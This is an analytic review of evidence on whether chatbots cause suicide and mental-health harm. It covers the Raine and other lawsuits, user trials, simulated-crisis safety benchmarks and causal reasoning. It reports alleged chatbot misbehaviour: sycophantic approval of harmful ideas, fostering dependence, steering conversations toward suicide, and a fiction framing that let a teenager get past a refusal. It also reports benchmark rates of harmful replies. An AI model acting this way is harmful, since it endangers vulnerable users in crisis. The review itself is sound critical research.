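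OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Mukesh (2025), in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*, describes a Washington Post analysis, based on data from the family's lawyers, that counted 74 warnings. OpenAI's figure may be higher because it includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted. The family's lawyers do not deny the referrals, but call them "perfunctory" and say that ChatGPT then carried on with the conversation.

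Both descriptions could be accurate. A referral that ends a discussion of methods is very different from one followed by the information Adam had asked for, and the total number of referrals doesn't show how many were of each kind. The total also needs to be compared with the number of messages about self-harm. The lawyers say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If ChatGPT made 100 referrals and each followed a different flagged message, about a quarter of the flagged messages received one.

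The family's lawyers also cite a misleading total. They say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But chatbots usually write longer messages than their users, and the total may include referrals to a suicide hotline, which are some of OpenAI's best evidence in its defense.

Adam once got past a refusal by claiming that he was creating a fictional character. OpenAI considers this evading a safeguard. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT had already shown him what to say by offering to help if his questions were for a piece of writing. If the chat log confirms that the offer came first, the design partly caused the misuse.

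The two sides also interpret his mother's silence differently. In March Adam leaned towards her so that she would notice an injury, then told ChatGPT that she had said nothing. OpenAI could count this among the cries for help that people ignored. The family's lawyers emphasise ChatGPT's reply that he was not invisible to it. In their view, the reply turned a moment his mother had missed into proof that only the chatbot cared. She may not have seen the mark. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that he and Adam's mother had "no idea" their son was suicidal, and that when they searched his phone after his death they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media.

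His testimony is also a reason to be cautious about cases like Mathias Habib's, in which the lawyers stress that the boy had no history of mental health problems. Without the chat log, the Raines might sincerely have said the same about Adam.

The log is less useful for judging the effect of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI then instructed it to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation. This change may be the most important design decision in the case, but Adam began using ChatGPT four months later, so we can't tell from his log how he would have reacted to the older rule.

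OpenAI relaxed its rules again in February 2025, when he was already a regular user. The lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. This is weak evidence that the rule change affected him, because his distress was growing over the same months and could also explain the increase.

The company's own tests are better evidence about the design. The lawyers cite results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-4o, the version Adam used. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in every single-question test, but in only 73.5 percent of longer conversations. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. The results and the acknowledgment support the claim that long conversations produce worse replies, but they don't show how often worse replies lead to a death.

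### What the other suits add on causation

In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others on 3 February. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it argued that their cases concern the same version of the same product, and they listed the same allegedly dangerous features for every case. If the cases stay together, one set of experts could address general causation for all the families, as happened in the social media litigation.

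But some cases concern suicides, and others concern delusions or breakdowns in people who survived. A study showing that ChatGPT can strengthen a delusion would not show that it can lead to suicide, and each family would still have to prove specific causation. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin survived and are suing over their own harm, so they have the advantage of being able to testify about what they believed and when. Their memories may have changed, but a jury can check them against the logs.

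The same lawyers cite section 401 of California's Penal Code, which John McCollum's parents also used against Ozzy Osbourne. The McCollums failed because Osbourne had taken no direct part in a specific suicide. Families suing OpenAI can point to messages sent to the person who died, sometimes within hours of the death, which looks much more like taking part. But the section also requires intent, and OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company intended a suicide. A family that overcame this objection would still need to show that the encouragement made a difference.

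*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people were plotting against him. First County Bank, acting for his mother's estate, has a separate suit among the coordinated cases. Both suits depend on whether ChatGPT strengthened the delusion or only repeated it. The misuse defence is harder to use against the mother's estate because she was not the user.

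Suits over shootings raise the question that Judge Boggs faced after the Paducah killings. OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) reports that victims' lawyers have filed 37 suits in California over an attack that left eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege that OpenAI failed to act on warnings about the shooter's violent intentions. To prove causation on that theory, they have to show that a report would probably have led the police or someone else to prevent the attack, not that ChatGPT made anyone violent.

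The allegations over the Florida State University shooting are more like those over the murder manual. Rinkerman describes the Florida disputes as mainly about information and guidance on how to hurt people. A gunman might have wanted to kill before he opened ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that its answers made the attack possible or deadlier.

Unhappy teenagers may seek out companion chatbots, which makes it harder to show that a chatbot caused the harm. *Emma v. Google* could help with this problem because the girl in that case allegedly came across the chatbot by chance on a school laptop. If she was only doing schoolwork at the time, it is harder to argue that unhappiness led her to it. But what happened afterwards could still have had other causes.

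The state suits need less proof of causation because they mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They might still make the company's internal research public, which would interest anyone studying general causation.

As Moen's review of the dockets found, no court had held a chatbot company liable on any of these theories by late October 2026.

### The features that set chatbots apart

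The lawyers in the coordinated cases say ChatGPT fostered dependence through its memory, humanlike manners, sycophancy and constant availability. They can distinguish a chatbot from a song or game mainly by these features, its personal replies and the distress that users disclose to it.

| Feature | Osbourne's records | Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games | Chatbots, as the families describe them |
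|---|---|---|---|
| Personal replies | None | Video games respond within limits set by their makers; in Dungeons & Dragons another player responds | New text in answer to each message |
| Memory of the user | None | Saved progress, or what other players remember | Stored personal details that shape later replies |
| Disclosed distress | Did not reach Osbourne | Did not reach the manufacturer | Reaches the company's software at once |
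| Constant availability | Yes, but nothing answers | Yes for video games; Dungeons & Dragons needs a group | Yes, with an answer at any hour |
| Sycophancy | None, since the words are fixed | Rewards for playing well | Agreement and praise, even for harmful ideas |

Osbourne's most successful defence was that he had no live exchange with particular listeners, and that defence is weaker for a chatbot that replies to each user personally. A chatbot company can answer that video games are interactive too, and that the Supreme Court protected them anyway. It can also argue that users shape what they receive, which is the more serious point about causation. A person in despair writes despairing messages and gets replies on the same subject, so a disturbing log partly records how the user already felt. In Sewell's case, however, Tech Justice Law says that the chatbot repeatedly steered the conversation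 back to suicide, which would mean it was doing more than responding to what he wrote.

A chatbot's memory undermines the argument, which Boggs accepted in the Paducah case, that a company can't anticipate one user's unusual reaction. A system that has stored months of someone's confidences has much more information about that person than the makers of *Doom* had about a player. Megan Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that such memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". OpenAI presented memory as a convenience that would make ChatGPT more helpful, and it could also help a chatbot recognise a crisis. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT instead used the information it had stored about Adam to seem closer to him, while its instructions were to assume good intentions in each new exchange.

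Once a user has disclosed distress, a chatbot company can hardly claim that it had no sign of danger, whereas the makers of *Doom* and Dungeons & Dragons could. The software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. OpenAI can reply that a score doesn't mean any person knew of the danger, and that scores can be badly wrong. For example, the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, received a self-harm score of zero.

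Disclosure matters to causation because it gives the company a chance to intervene. The McCollums had to imagine their son's life without a song, whereas the Raines can ask what would have happened if OpenAI had ended the conversation or alerted an adult. An alert would have told them that their son was in danger, which they did not know. OpenAI could object that frequent alerts would include many false alarms, and that teenagers who expected them might stop confiding in anyone.

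Because a chatbot is always available, it is harder to claim that it was only a brief influence among many. The plaintiffs in the Judas Priest case described one afternoon of about five hours, whereas Adam allegedly spent almost four hours a day with ChatGPT by March. But long exposure also leaves the families open to the objection, raised in the Dungeons & Dragons case, that a slow harm is not imminent. They can answer it only by pointing to what the chatbot wrote in the final hours.

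Availability could also protect people who have nobody to talk to at two in the morning. The families' claim that chatbots replace human confidants assumes that the user would otherwise have confided in a human. WKBW quotes Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before her death. Reiley said that "we won't and can't know" whether Sophie would have been more inclined to tell a person if she had not told the chatbot. There is at least some evidence that Adam would have confided in someone, because he was trying to let his family see that something was wrong.

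A sycophantic chatbot approves of whatever its user proposes and has no message of its own, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it was merely expressing an idea, as the court said Osbourne was free to do. Goldman says that generative AI tends to tell people what they want to hear, and he considers this tendency inherent in current models. If he is right, a family will struggle to show that a safer design was available. But the Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", which implies that the company could make a less flattering version.

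OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT did not simply tell Adam what he wanted to hear, since it kept suggesting that he seek help. A chatbot's agreement may add little if the user has already made up his mind, but it could have more effect on someone undecided, as Adam seems to have been when he wrote that he wanted to be stopped. Researchers can test in experiments whether a chatbot's approval makes people surer of what they already believe.

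## What studies of chatbot users have measured

Families suing chatbot makers say the products made users dependent, drew them away from other people and approved of their most dangerous ideas. Researchers have tested parts of these claims on several thousand volunteers, mostly adults. They have usually measured loneliness, mood or attachment, because suicide is too rare to study in trials of this size and no ethics committee would let researchers risk causing one. These measures are substitutes for the harm people fear, like the noise blasts in the video game experiments.

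### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to a chatbot every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Neither assignment significantly affected participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

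The trial also found that participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) cite this result in their case for stricter safety testing in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, but they accept that it does not show that the chatbot caused the problems. Because participants chose the extra time themselves, a bad month might have led someone both to talk to the chatbot more and to feel lonelier.

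The random assignments are better evidence about cause. An engaging voice, one of the humanlike features that families complain about, had no detectable effect in this study. That is mildly reassuring about short conversations, but participants were told to spend only about five minutes a day with the chatbot. By March 2025, Adam Raine was allegedly spending more than forty times as long with ChatGPT each day.

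Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that the same 981 people became more inclined over the four weeks to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to do so with a human, but only when their conversations with the chatbot turned personal. In two further experiments, the researchers asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human.

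These experiments support part of the families' account, that confiding in a chatbot can make a person more likely to confide in it again. But they measured stated preferences, and someone who says they would rather talk to an AI may still call a friend.

### Compared with word games, a diary or a stranger

The MIT trial compared versions of a chatbot but had no group that went without one, so it could not show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

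This result rules out a large average effect but not a small one. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them would miss a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

Guingrich and Graziano focused more on differences among the Replika users. Users with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the score measured only the size of the impact, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their friendships scored as high as someone who thought it had greatly damaged them. The finding suggests which users a companion might affect most, but it does not show that the effect is harmful.

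Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 first-semester students for a trial at the University of British Columbia, reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. Loneliness fell only among the students who texted another student, and chatting with Sam reduced it no more than keeping the diary did.

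Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The researchers warned that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier or do any other harm. They suspect that Sam failed to reduce loneliness because students could receive support from it but could not give any.

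In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the psychologist Ben Tappin argues from results like these that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would otherwise have been doing. This trial suggests that a student who talks to Sam instead of keeping a diary ends up no lonelier, but one who talks to Sam instead of a classmate misses a benefit.

Tappin also describes experiments in which chatbots did reduce loneliness. In one, fifteen minutes with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, helped about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not help. In another, a chatbot based on the later GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did, which conflicts with the result for Sam. Timing may explain the difference, since a pleasant conversation can improve someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely two weeks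 later.

The evidence of benefit is better for chatbots that experts design as treatment. Tappin reports that using one, Therabot, for four weeks significantly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse. Hopkins and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which purpose-built chatbots appeared to relieve depression and anxiety, but caution that ordinary chatbots have not gone through the same testing.

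Researchers know less about isolated older people, whom companion apps might help most. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants and found no statistically significant reduction in loneliness. The estimated reduction was 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large reduction in loneliness, no change or a large increase.

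### Making the same chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a companion's design more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted one language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship with the user.

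The team then assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats.

At first, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this difference widened over the month. They also felt about 10 points more understood and relied on the model slightly more. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

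Participants were randomly assigned to the different versions, so this is good evidence that a company can increase users' attachment by making a chatbot warmer. It supports the families' claim that dependence comes partly from design. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one, so a company could have this effect without an extreme design.

But becoming attached to a chatbot is not the same as becoming ill. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks, which does not show that the chatbot made anyone depressed. A 6-point increase in sadness at the end of a conversation is also very different from the despair that Sewell Setzer allegedly felt when he lost access to his chatbot.

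Participants found the model no more likeable, engaging or helpful when it could draw on their earlier chats, though the lawsuits might lead one to expect otherwise. The subject of conversation had a clearer effect. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the model about 9 points more than people who discussed politics.

### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in a study in *Science*. According to a summary by Hopkins and colleagues, Cheng's team found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

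The researchers then asked people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for half of them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were in the right and less inclined to apologise. They also trusted and preferred its replies, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep a chatbot sycophantic.

Tappin has two objections to treating this as proof that sycophantic chatbots harm society. First, the human respondents were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and a user's own friends might be as quick as a chatbot to take the user's side. Second, in one experiment the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so the difference between the groups may have come partly from its criticism and not only from the other chatbot's flattery.

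The first objection matters a great deal to whether the world would be better without chatbots, but less to the lawsuits. A family that blames ChatGPT's design has to compare it with a less flattering ChatGPT, much as Cheng and colleagues did. The second objection weakens the families' case more, because the realistic alternative is a candid and kind chatbot, not one instructed to condemn its user.

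The outcome, being too sure of oneself in a quarrel, is also mild and common. The experiment shows that a chatbot's approval can change what someone believes about their own conduct after a single conversation. It did not involve people with delusions or people thinking about suicide, so any claim that approval affects a suicidal person in the same way is an inference.

### Who seeks out a chatbot

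Surveys can include people who have chosen to use companion apps for months, which few trials do. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI. Heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, but people who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

These results could reflect reverse causation, with unhappiness leading people to chatbots rather than chatbots making people unhappy. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people are lonely, that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and that 20 percent of lonely people become heavy users, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The heavy users would then include 40 lonely people and 40 who were not lonely. Half of the heavy users would be lonely, compared with about 17 percent of the other people, so a survey would find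 a strong link even though chatbots had made nobody lonely.

Researchers who follow the same people over time can see what changed first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The families describe the same sequence. The technology news site 404 Media reports that a separate study questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier.

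Even a year-long study cannot fully separate the two directions of cause and effect. A slowly worsening depression could make someone withdraw from friends, turn to a chatbot and report lower well-being, in that order. The Character.AI study also lost 63 percent of its participants. Its researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but that relies on assumptions about people who stopped responding. If the unhappiest users left the study, or the most contented ones got bored and deleted the app, results from the remaining 439 would be skewed.

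*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 3 percent of adult students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a small part of that figure is right, the benefit across millions of users could be large. But these students, like parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death, cannot observe what would have happened without it. The survey was also skewed because it could include students whom a chatbot had helped but not students who had died.

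The debate about psychosis and suicide still relies heavily on anecdotes, so Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, want researchers to link donated chat logs to health records. Those records would include people who became seriously ill or died. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, treats dependence on companions and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but says that nobody has yet quantified them as causal effects across a population.

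### Simulated crises

Because researchers can't assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that might give bad advice, some simulate the teenager instead. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare companion apps with general-purpose chatbots. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people in crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The character was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half.

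Liao and colleagues collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan, glorifying death or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how often a conversation with each product contained at least five instances of such behaviour.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
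|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps did badly even when the character was supposed to be a friend or a therapist. They also rarely referred the user to crisis services (5.4 percent, versus 82.9 percent for the general-purpose chatbots). When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps' replies generally got worse, while those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini got better. In conversations with the two teenage characters who were thinking about suicide, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances and the general-purpose chatbots averaged 4.2.

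Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, is an exception to the contrast between companions and assistants. It recognised most of the crises but behaved about as badly as Replika, which shows that a chatbot can identify a crisis and still respond harmfully. General-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0 harmful instances across all the conversations, but would have averaged about 2.7 without Grok. Even the best products, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each produced at least one harmful instance in nearly half of their conversations.

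The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review does not show that GPT-5.4 applied those definitions correctly to each reply. The company that makes GPT-5.4 also makes GPT-5.5, one of the two products GPT-5.4 scored as safest. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge could favour one company's models. Such bias might change the order of products with similar scores, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 85 percent.

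Zuromski and colleagues review earlier tests with similar results. When campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old, a chatbot gave harmful answers 44 percent of the time. In another test, 30 percent of the chatbots supported a fictional girl who used a euphemism to say she wanted to die. Newer chatbots handle direct statements about suicide much better than older ones did, but they still do poorly when a user hints at suicide over several messages, as teenagers often do.

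### From a bad reply to a harmed person

A bad reply is a hazard, something that could cause harm, as a wet floor could cause a fall. To know how many people a wet floor injures, one needs to know how many walk across it and how many of them fall. The same applies to chatbots:

extra deaths = people in crisis who receive bad replies × average increase in each person's risk of dying

Simulations give a rough idea of how often a vulnerable person might receive a bad reply, provided real users write as the simulated ones do. They can't show how often such a reply leads to a death, because the simulated users are language models. If most people in crisis ignored what the chatbot wrote, the companion apps could score terribly and cause few deaths, while a product with much better scores could still cause some if a few people in crisis took a bad reply seriously.

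Morrin and colleagues, who include several psychiatrists, explain why better transcripts would not fill this gap. Two people can write almost the same words while one is calm and the other is close to acting, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. Morrin and colleagues also argue that a chatbot can do harm even if a judge would mark none of its replies as bad, for instance if a user stops sleeping or withdraws from other people. A simulated test may therefore overstate one product's danger and miss another's.

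Tests that rate a chatbot's replies also don't measure whether those replies help the user. Most tests give a chatbot credit for recommending a crisis line, but Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, and none of them had called a crisis line. Some found the suggestion distressing. Cha and colleagues showed chatbots' replies to 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The practitioners thought that some replies that looked appropriate could leave a child worse off. Existing tests often score a refusal as safe, but a child who was already reluctant to ask for help may then stop asking.

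There is some experimental evidence that the form of a reply can change what a distressed person does. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, describe a randomised study on an online platform in which some users received a short, structured exercise as well as the usual crisis-line information. Those users became less hopeless and were more than twice as likely to use the resources offered. The exercise was not an open-ended chatbot, and Morris runs a company with paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI. But the result makes it harder to argue that text on a screen cannot influence someone in a crisis, whether helpfully or harmfully.

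### A 13-year-old with mania

Case reports often describe patients in more detail than any survey. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a report in *BJPsych Open*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department in Britain. For a week she had had cold symptoms, had not slept, and had been confused and behaving strangely. She had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever, spoke rapidly, believed she was specially important, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

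Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way about her. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it and called it "a replacement friend".

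Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward and ran extensive tests. They found no underlying physical disease, which makes physical illness, an important alternative explanation to the chatbot, less likely.

Several other possible explanations remain. Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a viral illness, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of affective disorder, a group of illnesses that includes depression and bipolar disorder. She was also under pressure at school and had suffered romantic rejections. About two months after the mania she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which often begins in adolescence without any chatbot use.

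The lost sleep is particularly hard to interpret. Going without sleep can trigger mania in people who are prone to it, so the long nights with the chatbot could have helped bring on the episode. But early mania also reduces the need for sleep and makes people talkative, so the long nights could have been a symptom. To tell which, a doctor would want to know whether her sleep first changed before or after the conversations grew long.

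The chatbot implied that the girl had supernatural powers, and she came to believe in her own grandeur and heard her ancestors speak. This resemblance is better evidence, but only that the conversations may well have shaped what she believed while she was ill, even if she would have become ill without them. Her recovery does not show whether the chatbot contributed to her illness, because she also received an antipsychotic drug and three weeks of intensive treatment at home.

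Aquilina concludes that chatbots, in combination with other risk factors, may help bring on or prolong serious mental illness. This is a reasonable possibility to investigate, but a single case has no comparison group. Psychiatrists are also more likely to write up a patient with an alarming chat log than one who became manic without using a chatbot.

### How much of this concerns minors

Most of the widely publicized lawsuits involve teenagers, but none of the trials described above was designed to study anyone under 18. Most of the trials enrolled adults from the general public, and the UBC trial enrolled university students. Teenagers care more about social approval than adults do, so a companion might affect them more strongly, but results from adults cannot show whether it does.

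Researchers know much more about how many minors use chatbots than about how chatbots affect them. Schleider and Morris report that 42 percent of Americans aged 13 and 14 used generative AI apps in 2025, as did about half of those aged 15 to 17. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which a quarter had used chatbots for mental health support. These figures indicate how many young people a harmful or helpful design could reach.

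Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, reviewed the evidence on chatbots and young people in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. They found no evaluation that had used real conversations between distressed young people and chatbots. They also found no research that had followed young users over time to measure whether chatbots change their risk of suicide or their willingness to seek help. They conclude that the real-world effect on youth suicide risk is unknown.

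The same review presents the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, evidently Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, as demonstrations of the serious harm chatbots can do. That is a stronger claim than the evidence it reviews can support. Three months later, Hopkins and colleagues were more careful, writing that chatbots' role in such deaths is uncertain and that nobody has established a direct causal link.

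Chatbot companies can record whether a young user who receives a crisis line's number clicks on it, but Zuromski and colleagues note that outside researchers have no access to those records.

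## What evidence would show a distinctive causal role

Anyone studying whether chatbots raise young users' risk of suicide must first decide what to compare chatbot use with, because talking to a chatbot could be riskier than talking to a friend but safer than talking to no one.

### Worse than what?

An AI companion has a distinctive causal role if it causes more harm than the same person would have met through a song, a game, a search engine or another person. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes a causal effect as the difference between what happened to someone after an exposure and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers compare groups of people. The comparison is fair only if the groups would have had the same risk under the same exposure.

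Each comparison needs a different control group.

| Chatbot compared with | What the control group does | What a worse result with the chatbot would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Whatever they would otherwise have done | Using the chatbot does these people more harm than good |
| A song or game | Reads or plays a fixed story on the same subject | Personal replies add harm beyond the subject itself |
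| A search engine | Looks up the same questions | Conversation adds harm beyond the information |
| A human confidant | Talks to a friend or a trained volunteer | The chatbot is worse than the person it might replace |
| A safer chatbot | Uses the same chatbot with one feature changed | That feature contributes to the harm |

Lawsuits over a chatbot's design mostly depend on the last comparison, and the argument about earlier panics depends on the second.

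Comparing a chatbot with a song is difficult because the two usually differ in content as well as in whether they reply. Researchers could solve this by pairing volunteers. One would talk to a chatbot about a painful memory, and the other would read the finished conversation as a story. Both would see the same words, but only the first would get replies to their own messages. For safety, the volunteers would have to be low-risk adults, and the researchers would measure something mild, such as hopelessness or willingness to confide in a friend.

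In the "no chatbot" comparison, whether a chatbot raises or lowers the number of suicide attempts can depend on what its users would otherwise have been doing, as Tappin's argument implies. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a month 12 of every 1,000 distressed teenagers would attempt suicide if they spent their evenings alone, 8 if they talked to a friend and 11 if they talked to a chatbot. If 80 percent of the chatbot's users would otherwise have been alone and the rest with a friend, 11.2 per 1,000 would have attempted suicide without it, so the chatbot slightly reduces attempts. If only half would have been alone, the figure without it is 10, so the chatbot increases attempts.

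### Bradford Hill's considerations

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out the nine considerations that an expert witness later applied to social media in K.G.M.'s case. Hill insisted that they were not rules, that none of them could prove causation, and that none was required. He meant them to help answer whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect.

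Hill's considerations for judging causation start from an association too clear to attribute to chance. Nobody has yet measured such an association between chatbots and suicide, so the considerations are more useful for planning studies than for deciding whether chatbots cause suicide.

Hill put the strength of the association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers, and any other explanation would have required a factor so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily have found it. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, and Hill found it much easier to think of other explanations, such as diet or lack of exercise. Similarly, if heavy chatbot users had a suicide rate 20 percent higher than similar teenagers, loneliness could easily explain it, but a rate ten times as high would be hard to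 explain by loneliness. Hill also warned against dismissing weak associations, since few people who carry the bacteria that cause meningitis ever fall ill.

On timing, Bradford Hill asked whether the suspected cause came before the disease. A diet might lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease might change what people eat. Similarly, chatbot use might lead to depression, or depression might lead people to use chatbots.

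Hill also looked for a dose-response pattern, meaning more harm with more exposure. Shimonovich and colleagues think people overrate this criterion, because a third factor can easily produce the pattern. If the loneliest teenagers spend the most hours with a chatbot and are also at the highest risk, risk will rise with hours even if the chatbot has no effect.

Researchers could test for links between chatbot use and self-harm where chatbots should have no effect. For example, they could check whether heavy users had harmed themselves more often than other people before they first opened a chatbot. A chatbot can't have caused that earlier self-harm, so any difference would show how much the groups' risk differed to begin with. To test whether confiding in a chatbot matters, researchers could also check whether hours spent asking one about spreadsheets predict suicide attempts as well as hours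 spent confiding do.

Critics who cite rock lyrics and Dungeons & Dragons rely on analogy, another of Hill's considerations. Hill used it for the opposite purpose, to argue that after thalidomide doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. Shimonovich and colleagues see little use for analogy, and these opposite uses suggest why, since people can usually find an analogy that supports what they already believe.

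Hill thought the strongest support for a causal claim might come from experiments, including changes made for reasons other than research. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when he would have expected one. Eleven died of nasal cancer, which is normally very rare. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, and no man who joined after that developed nasal cancer. Hill considered this proof of a grave hazard, although nobody had identified the substance responsible.

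### When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot

Chatbot companies often make changes that researchers can also use as natural experiments. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered, restricted or shut down an AI companion. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for other events.

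Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes took effect. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose more when the change cut off a way users had related to the companion. These increases suggest that taking a chatbot away is not automatically safe.

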